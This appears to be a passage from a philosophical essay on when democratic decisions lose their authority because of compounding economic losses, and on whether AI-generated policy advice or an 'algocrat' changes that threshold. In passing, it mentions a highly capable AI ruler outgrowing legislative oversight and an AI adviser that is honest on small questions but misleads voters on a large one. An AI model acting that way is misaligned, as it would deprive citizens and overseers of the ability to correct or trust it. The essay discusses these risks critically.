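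Under a limit, two acts can each be acceptable but exceed the limit together, as with Tarsney's two risky promises. In the version on Huemer's blog, Fake Nous, a court may never punish anyone who is more than 5% likely to be innocent. It may convict either of two defendants who each have a 4% chance of being innocent, whatever happens to the other, but apparently not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both.

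The words "whether or not" matter in cases like Huemer's bomb, which someone can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but which explodes if both are cut. The principle allows for this case because cutting the red wire is right only if the blue one is intact. Two economic policies can interact in the same way, for example if a country could manage without its port or without its railway, but not without both. The five parliaments don't interact this way, because each one reduces growth by the same amount whatever the others do.

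One answer is to judge the whole sequence, so that earlier acts make the last one wrong. Huemer objects that a large country holds millions of trials, so even an extremely careful system would exceed the limit. It is also unclear whose acts belong in the sequence. If other people's acts count, each new jury must demand stronger evidence because of what earlier juries did. If they don't, a juror who has already convicted a defendant whose guilt was doubtful needs stronger evidence than a fellow juror who has not.

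The parliaments raise the same difficulty. Suppose the fifth parliament is the best of the five and raises growth to 2.8%. The gap still passes 15% in its last year. If the duty to obey lapses at that point, only the parliament that did the least damage loses its authority. It would not help to say that all five decisions lose authority together, because votes held sixteen years later would then determine that people had no duty to obey the first parliament.

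Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend limits on risk by arguing that moral constraints protect individual people rather than sums of people. Each defendant faces only a 4% risk of unjust punishment, so nobody has a complaint about the combined risk of 7.84%. Huemer answers that this argument fails when two acts threaten the same person, because the risks to that person do add up. Losses from lost growth mostly fall on the same people repeatedly. Someone who lives under all five parliaments bears the losses from all five, so the argument doesn't support the threshold, though it might still work for the court.

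Huemer thinks moderate theories avoid the problem because they give every reason a finite weight. If punishing a person who is certainly innocent counts for 100, punishing someone with a 4% chance of being innocent counts for 4, so small risks never jump from counting for nothing to counting for everything. A threshold view of democratic authority is also moderate, but if it gives no weight to losses below *T*, it has the same problem with small losses instead of small risks.

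If we simply weigh the reasons to obey against the losses, repeating a loss doesn't end a duty that survives a single one. Suppose each term's vote gives people a reason of weight 10 to comply and leads to a loss of weight 4. One vote binds, because 10 outweighs 4. Five votes also bind, because the reasons to comply now total 50 and the losses total 20. The series seems to lose its authority only if we compare the losses from five decisions with the authority of one. Anyone who proposes a fixed limit on the combined loss has to explain why it shouldn't rise with the number of votes.

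Another reason to doubt that the fifth parliament's laws stop binding is that disobedience in year 17 cannot undo the slow growth of the previous sixteen years. It could avert only the 3.8% loss that the fifth parliament would add, and disobeying the first parliament could have averted just as much. If what matters is the harm that disobedience would prevent, as threshold deontologists hold, then either all five decisions bind or none does.

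The accumulated loss matters more as evidence. One term of slow growth could easily be bad luck, but critics can use five such terms to argue that the country makes economic policy badly. Estlund, Viehoff and Walton all judge procedures or institutions partly by what they are likely to do, so a long record of avoidable losses could weaken the case for a particular way of making decisions. The case would weaken gradually, and the year in which the gap passed 15% would have no special significance. The natural response would be to change how parliament decides on economic policy, rather than to ignore the most recent law.

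### Changing course

Voters can also remove a government whose policies have failed, but how much this helps depends on whether the economy then catches up. Suppose that after four years of slow growth under policy (c), income grows at 4% for four years because firms adopt the methods and machines they had put off. Income then returns almost exactly to the benchmark. The whole episode costs about 0.14 of a year's income, discounted at 5%, which is less than the single sacrifice under policy (a). Without any catching up, it costs 1.9 years' income, which is more than policy (a).

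Economists disagree about how much catching up to expect. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, recalled learning that shocks to national income sometimes appear to be permanent. Cowen's explanation was that most new ideas don't disappear once people have them, and that good institutions build on them. But Cowen also says the weakest point of his book is the possibility that progress tends to return to some average, which would make improvements temporary and leave no enduring benefits to pursue. For *T*, that would be good news, because the damage from bad votes would be temporary too.

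Many policy mistakes also lower the level of income without permanently lowering its growth. A tariff on foreign machinery, for example, may slow growth for a few years while factories adjust to higher costs, after which the economy grows as fast as before from a lower level. Suppose a policy adds one percentage point to the gap each year, as policy (c) does at first, but a tenth of the existing gap closes each year as firms copy better methods from abroad. The gap stops growing at about 10%, when as much closes each year as the policy adds, so it never reaches 15%. In the first few years, nobody could tell this policy from policy (c) using the income figures alone.

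A decision that permanently lowered growth would be unusual. It would have to affect something that keeps producing new ideas or investment, such as research, education or the openness of markets to new firms, and it would have to survive every later election. Even then, the loss depends on assuming that the best policy would keep delivering 3% growth for decades.

### The evidence on democracy and growth

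If a long record of slow growth counts against an institution, it matters whether the alternatives would do better. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) uses data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimates that a country that becomes a democracy has about 20% higher income per head 25 years later than it would otherwise have had. Simple comparisons had often missed this because dictatorships tend to fall during economic crises, so new democracies start from an unusually low point. After adjusting for that dip, the paper also uses waves of democratisation across neighbouring countries to separate democracy's effects from those of other changes, and finds a similar increase of about 25%.

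The economic gains from democracy come slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years and only a little richer after ten to fifteen. A term of office is therefore too short to judge a political system by its growth, just as it is too short to notice policy (c).

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects. *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness* (Eberhardt 2022) uses the same data but lets the effect differ between countries, and finds an average gain of about 10%. It also finds that some of the 2019 results lose statistical significance if researchers drop 3% to 7% of the observations. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data* (Doucette 2024) explains that such estimates are fragile because the number of countries is limited and few change regime more than once or twice. In thousands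 of simulations on real data, standard methods could reliably detect an effect only if democracy made countries at least 16% richer. The average estimate across many reasonable analyses was 9%. When the true effect is that small, studies that find a significant result will tend to exaggerate it.

Part of democracy's apparent economic benefit may also come from how countries treat one another. When the Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth* accounts for the economic sanctions that democracies impose on non-democracies, the effect of democracy between 1960 and 2010 generally becomes insignificant or negative. Democracy could still have made countries richer, but some of the gain would be a reward from powerful democracies rather than a result of better decisions at home.

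The most unfavourable result is in Narita (2021), *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*. In a version updated in 2025, Narita estimates that between 2001 and 2019, a rise in democracy roughly equal to the difference between Mexico and Denmark lowered growth by 2.2 percentage points a year, more than twice the gap under policy (c). Narita suggests that many democracies turned to populism and protectionism, which weakened trade and investment. They also had less income inequality and slower growth in carbon emissions, so voters may have gained other things they wanted in exchange for some of the lost growth.

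This finding warrants caution. Narita's main results compare more democratic countries with less democratic ones, whereas Acemoglu and Eberhardt follow countries as they become democratic. Narita relies on historical facts, such as the death rates of European settlers and the languages people speak, to isolate the effect of democracy. These could affect growth today in other ways, such as through trade links or schooling. Narita tests for this and the results barely change, but such tests can't rule out these other effects. Growth also tended to be lower in countries that became more democratic during the period, but there were too few changes to show that democracy was the cause.

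Researchers also disagree about whether democracy changes the level of income or its rate of growth. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate an effect on the level, and Eberhardt finds signs of a one-off gain. *Democracy Doesn't Always Happen Overnight*, which treats democratisation as a process with several stages, finds a permanent effect on growth. This distinction is important for a threshold view because even a small permanent difference in growth eventually produces a 40% gap in income, which a one-off gain of 10% never does.

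None of these studies measures what happens when voters in an established democracy reject a better economic policy, so they cannot show how often a vote leads to anything like policy (c). They are more useful for judging what a country would risk by giving up elections. In *Democracy in Decline*, Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2025) studied countries where democracy broke down between 1999 and 2023 and found that income per head was 4–6% lower after two decades than it would otherwise have been. Policy (c) costs about 18% over the same period. On income alone, a country stuck with policy (c) might gain from a new regime if that regime adopted the best policy and kept to it, but the averages give no reason to expect this.

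Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt trace most of the loss to the end of free and fair elections, which let people remove a government. Weaker courts and less freedom of expression made much less difference to income. This supports the reply that voters can change course, since the power to do so seems to have economic value even though voters often use it badly.

Partial departures from democracy may be worse than complete ones. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) use data for about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024 to compare full democracies and full autocracies with hybrid regimes, which hold elections but have weak limits on those in power. They find that income per head is roughly 20% lower in hybrid regimes than in either of the others, and that this isn't just a temporary effect of changing systems. One official who blocks a ruinous budget doesn't turn a democracy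 into a hybrid regime, but officials who regularly set aside votes they consider too costly might. Policy (c) would take about 23 years to do as much damage as that change.

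## What changes when the better policy comes from an AI system?

Suppose an AI system could identify the best economic policy for a country. The loss *L* from an ordinary vote might then grow, as it did when economists abroad invented a better tax code, but now a better code might arrive every few months. If a country's income grows by 3% a year and an AI system finds policies that would give 5%, its income will be more than 15% below the benchmark by year 9.

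AI might also weaken the democratic case for obeying a vote. If being ruled by a machine is less degrading than being ruled by a class of experts, overriding a vote to follow the machine might be a smaller wrong than overriding it to follow the experts.

### Would an AI ruler be a superior?

In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI system that governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would know what citizens want but would decide for itself how much their preferences should count. Lechterman argues that people who value democracy only for its results would be morally obliged to hand power to an algocrat once it was reliable enough.

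Lechterman also doubts that people who value democracy as a form of social equality have a good reply to the case for rule by AI. They object to kings and oligarchs because giving some people more power than others suggests that those people are wiser or worthier. An algocrat would not live among the citizens or expect privileges from them, and nobody would doubt that it was cleverer than they were.

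Viehoff's account seems open to the same argument, since it allows a coin toss to settle common matters, and an algocrat that nobody controlled would be like a coin that nearly always landed on the right answer. Christiano's account is less open to it, because it requires people to be able to see that society treats them as equals. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that citizens may be unable to tell whether a vastly more capable ruler treats them as equals, even if it does.

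Lechterman thinks one other interest might remain. People who vote can see their society as partly their own work, and under an algocrat they could feel alienated from it even if it served them well. But Lechterman calls the weight of this interest "unclear" and suspects many people would give it up for a dramatic reduction in injustice. In a 2021 survey Lechterman cites, 51% of Europeans and over 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Replacing some politicians is much less drastic than abolishing elections, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would feel under an algocrat.

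On a sliding scale, a smaller wrong means a lower threshold. In an earlier example with invented figures, the threshold was 2 × (10 + *v*)% of a year's income, where *v* was the badness of denying people an equal say. Suppose *v* is 15, with 12 from social equality and 3 from the interest in not being alienated, so the threshold is 50%. If AI rule removes the objection from equality, *v* falls to 3 and the threshold to 26%. A loss of 30% would then justify setting a vote aside for an algocrat, but not for a committee of economists.

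However, Lechterman compares systems of government, whereas the threshold applies to disobeying a vote, and the one who disobeys is usually a person. A minister who replaces the voters' tariff with one that an AI system recommends still uses power that other citizens lack, so *v* is still 15. *v* would fall only if the system could take over without anybody overriding the voters, for example because they had voted to let it set tariffs. But then people who follow the system are also obeying the vote.

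### The people behind the system

An AI system also has owners and engineers. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a 2022 paper on power and democratic values, argues that if one person has power over another, the two presumptively stand in a hierarchy. A firm that could retrain the algocrat overnight would have power over every citizen, even if it never used that power. The objection from equality would then apply to the firm, perhaps more strongly than to a committee of economists, whose members at least have to argue with one another.

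*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) defends using automated systems to administer the law. It follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in defining domination as exposure to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere. A police officer with wide discretion to search people has such power. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system can't dominate anyone because it has no will of its own, but they accept that a bank's lending algorithm may transmit the will of the bankers. To avoid this, they say, the people's representatives should adopt the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept.

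These conditions support automation within a democracy, but an algocrat that had replaced the elected assembly would have no representatives to answer to. Sparks and Jayaram were also thinking of systems that apply rules, such as red-light cameras, whereas a system that decides what the common good requires looks more like an agent. Rost argues that, by Pettit's standard, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

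A defender might compare the algocrat to a central bank, which sets interest rates without a vote. But a legislature can monitor a central bank and take back its powers. Rost thinks this relationship could reverse with a far more capable system, which would understand the legislature much better than the legislature understood it.

If a few people control an AI system that makes policy, they become the other citizens' superiors, but without anyone in control, the system can't be corrected. The citizens could instead control it together. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman argue that the case for democratic control of AI should rest on relationships between people, which provide reasons that don't depend on outcomes. But citizens who share control need a way to settle disagreements about the system. If they vote, we can still ask how bad the results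 must be before those votes stop binding.

### What a people achieves

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, agrees that the most popular objections to rule by the competent do not apply to an AI system that decides better than any person or group. But Donahue thinks every form of rule by the competent gives a people, as distinct from its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

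One country might abolish slavery after decades of argument, while in another an algocrat abolishes it by decree. The former slaves are equally free in both, but only the first people has achieved something. Donahue calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. It doesn't depend on whether anyone is a superior, so it would still hold even if Lechterman is right about equality. If the opportunity for such an achievement were worth 9% of a year's income, *v* would rise from 3 to 12 and the threshold from 26% to 44%.

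No one has shown how to arrive at a figure like 9%, and the right figure probably varies widely. Building a record takes many decisions, so overriding one vote on import quotas removes very little of the opportunity, while permanent rule by an algocrat removes nearly all of it. The objection therefore supports a much higher threshold for replacing an assembly than for setting aside one of its decisions. The objection also seems more relevant to slavery than to the rate of sales tax.

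A critic could add that voters who refuse good policies for fifty years build a record of failure. Donahue could answer that a people's successes are its own only if it was also free to fail. This answer is reasonable when the people who fail suffer the harm themselves, but less convincing when much of the harm falls on their children.

### Advice that voters can refuse

An AI system that only recommends policies raises few of these worries. Rost cites a classification that separates binding from non-binding AI authority, and places the harder cases where the authority is binding and the process is undemocratic. Non-binding advice leaves everyone with the same vote they had before. A people that debates the advice and adopts it has also achieved something, though perhaps less than if it had found the policy itself.

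In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) similarly argue that large language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss systems that summarise what a population thinks. They would use the summaries to guide people, never to make binding decisions, and they warn that people may come to rely on them too much. Policy advice from an AI system carries the same risk, because voters who approved whatever the system proposed would keep their formal power but make little use of it.

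When voters can adopt the best policy but refuse it, one could argue that a threshold view should ignore the resulting loss. Such a view concerns how much people should sacrifice for the sake of democracy, and here democracy requires no sacrifice. The loss comes from the voters' refusal, and they could avoid it without giving up elections.

This is a good argument against abolishing elections, but it doesn't show that the particular decision is binding. Voters could also have chosen the benchmark policy instead of (a), (b) or (c). If that were enough to excuse a loss, no democratic decision would reach *T*.

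The distinction matters more when people judge a whole institution by what it is likely to do, as Walton and Estlund do. An assembly with good advice is more likely to govern well, so a reliable adviser should strengthen the case for keeping the assembly, unless the voters predictably ignore the adviser.

Saying that "the voters" refused is also misleading. If 55% reject the advice, the other 45% suffer the loss too, as do children, who have no vote. Patients may refuse an operation because they will bear the consequences, but parents have much less freedom to refuse one for a child. An electorate is in both positions, since it decides for itself and for others. The 55% have little ground for complaint because they refused freely, but that is no reason to dismiss the complaints of everyone else.

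Voters aren't always mistaken when they reject a recommended policy. They might turn down 5% growth because they want shorter working hours or don't want a motorway through a forest. A benchmark that counts only income would record a large loss even though the voters got what they wanted. An AI adviser can identify the best policy only with information about how much people care about such things, and voting is one way people provide that information.

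### Refusing the same advice again

Repeated refusals can create a compounding gap like the one under policy (c), but voters who refuse repeatedly may also know more about the system than voters who refuse once. Sensible voters may reject a new AI system's recommendation to abolish a tariff because they have no reason to trust the system yet. Rost explains that, on Raz's account, people don't need to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record.

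Suppose voters initially think the system is equally likely to be good, picking the better of two policies 80% of the time, or no better than a coin flip. If it is right in 8 of its first 10 tests, they should be about 87% confident that it is good. If it is right in 16 of 20, they should be about 98% confident. Rejecting its recommendation is therefore much harder to defend after those 20 tests than before any testing.

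If voters reject the tariff reform, there are no results to check, and after ten such refusals they may know no more than they did at the start. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as countries that took similar advice or a trial in one region. Voters have a weaker excuse for refusing a cheap, reversible trial than for refusing an untested national reform.

Even so, a democracy's refusal to adopt the AI system's policy can be unreasonable and still bind its citizens, because the duty to obey is meant to cover mistaken decisions. Anyone who claimed to judge when the evidence for the policy was good enough to end that duty would also face Estlund's question of why being an expert makes someone the boss.

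A long series of refusals could still weaken the duty indirectly if it revealed selfish motives, which Viehoff thinks can deprive a vote of authority. Voters who reject well-tested advice for decades may not care about the people who bear the loss, or they may distrust the company that runs the system. That distrust could be reasonable even after 16 successes in 20 tests, because a company could give honest advice on small questions and then mislead voters on a large one.

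### What researchers have measured

So far we have assumed that the AI system's advice is good. Research from 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence about real systems, but much of it doesn't measure whether their advice makes people better off.

The best evidence concerns forecasts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans for economics studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments, and asked them to predict the results. Those results became public only after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people), against 0.082 for a simple rule that predicted the average effect in the other papers. Astra's mean squared error,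 which penalises large misses more heavily, was 39% lower than the rule's.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. This affects the threshold because the figure of 2 × (10 + *v*)% applies to people who are right half the time when they predict a large loss. If they are right with probability *p*, the threshold becomes (10 + *v*)/*p*. With *v* at 15, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 50% to about 28%, with no change in the value of democracy. Better forecasts could therefore do more to justify disobedience than any argument about whether a machine can be a superior.

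Vivalt's results come from tests against real outcomes, so they are much stronger evidence than opinions about how sensible the advice sounds. But predicting what a programme will do is only part of choosing a policy. The effects found in an experiment may also change when a whole country adopts the programme. For example, a training course may help a few hundred people find jobs, but help far less if everyone takes it and competes for the same jobs.

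*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces a test based on 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models receive only evidence from before a decision, then predict whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether those groups will gain or lose. Some correct answers come from official outcomes and others from experts' assessments, so a model can score well partly by agreeing with experts.

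In other studies, people rate advice directly. Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, had the 2024 model GPT-4o write recommendations from evidence in reports about care homes, fostering and child protection. Experts with government policymaking experience gave the recommendations average scores of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 out of 3 and considered about 60% of them actionable, though the experts did not agree very closely. Newer models would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would not show whether children or care home residents were better off afterwards.

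*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compares advice on social security in China from human researchers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. It says that the models draw connections across fields that human specialists might miss, but that its method cannot quantify how differently models and humans perform. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests that models are perhaps most capable as drafters in policymaking. Good drafting could raise an expert's rating of a recommendation without improving the policy.

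The most favourable results for AI as a policymaker come from simulations. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a tax system designed by a language model produced the best social outcome of the four tested. One of the other three used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which bases tax rates partly on how strongly people's earnings respond to them. *LLM Economist* (2025) also uses Saez's formula and the US tax system as comparisons, in a simulated economy where a small language model makes the decisions of 100 workers.

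A tax that works well for simulated workers may not do so for real ones. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people are less averse to losses than real people and discount the future more heavily. An AI planner that tested its policies on them might undervalue reforms whose benefits take decades to build up, and voters would lose most by refusing reforms of that kind.

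### From good forecasts to a richer country

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Vivalt's questions are easy to verify because each has a numerical answer. Choosing a country's economic policy is much more open-ended, because people disagree about the goals and can't check most of the results for years. The rejected papers were about AI rather than economics, and the researchers expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the gap is more a reason for caution about today's systems than a prediction about later ones.

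Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast society changes. If they are right, the benchmark for judging the voters' policy is lower. Suppose income is 40,000 under the voters' policy and would be 50,000 under the AI system's policy if officials carried it out perfectly. The loss seems to be 20%. But if officials could achieve only half the gain, the best available income is 45,000 and the loss is about 11%. If the duty to obey ends at a loss of 15%, the voters' decision still binds. Better institutions would raise the benchmark again, even if the AI system stayed the same.

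None of these studies follows a country that adopted AI advice and compares it with one that refused, and no other study seems to have shown a lasting difference in outcomes for a whole society. Such a difference could take many years to detect. If the advice raised growth from 2% to 3% a year, and researchers could reliably detect only gains of at least 16%, as in Doucette's simulations, they would have to wait until year 16. A country that refused the advice throughout would pass the threshold of a 15% shortfall in year 17, as under policy (c), so its voters would have reliable evidence of the loss only about a year beforehand. Anyone who wanted to act sooner would have to rely on forecasts.
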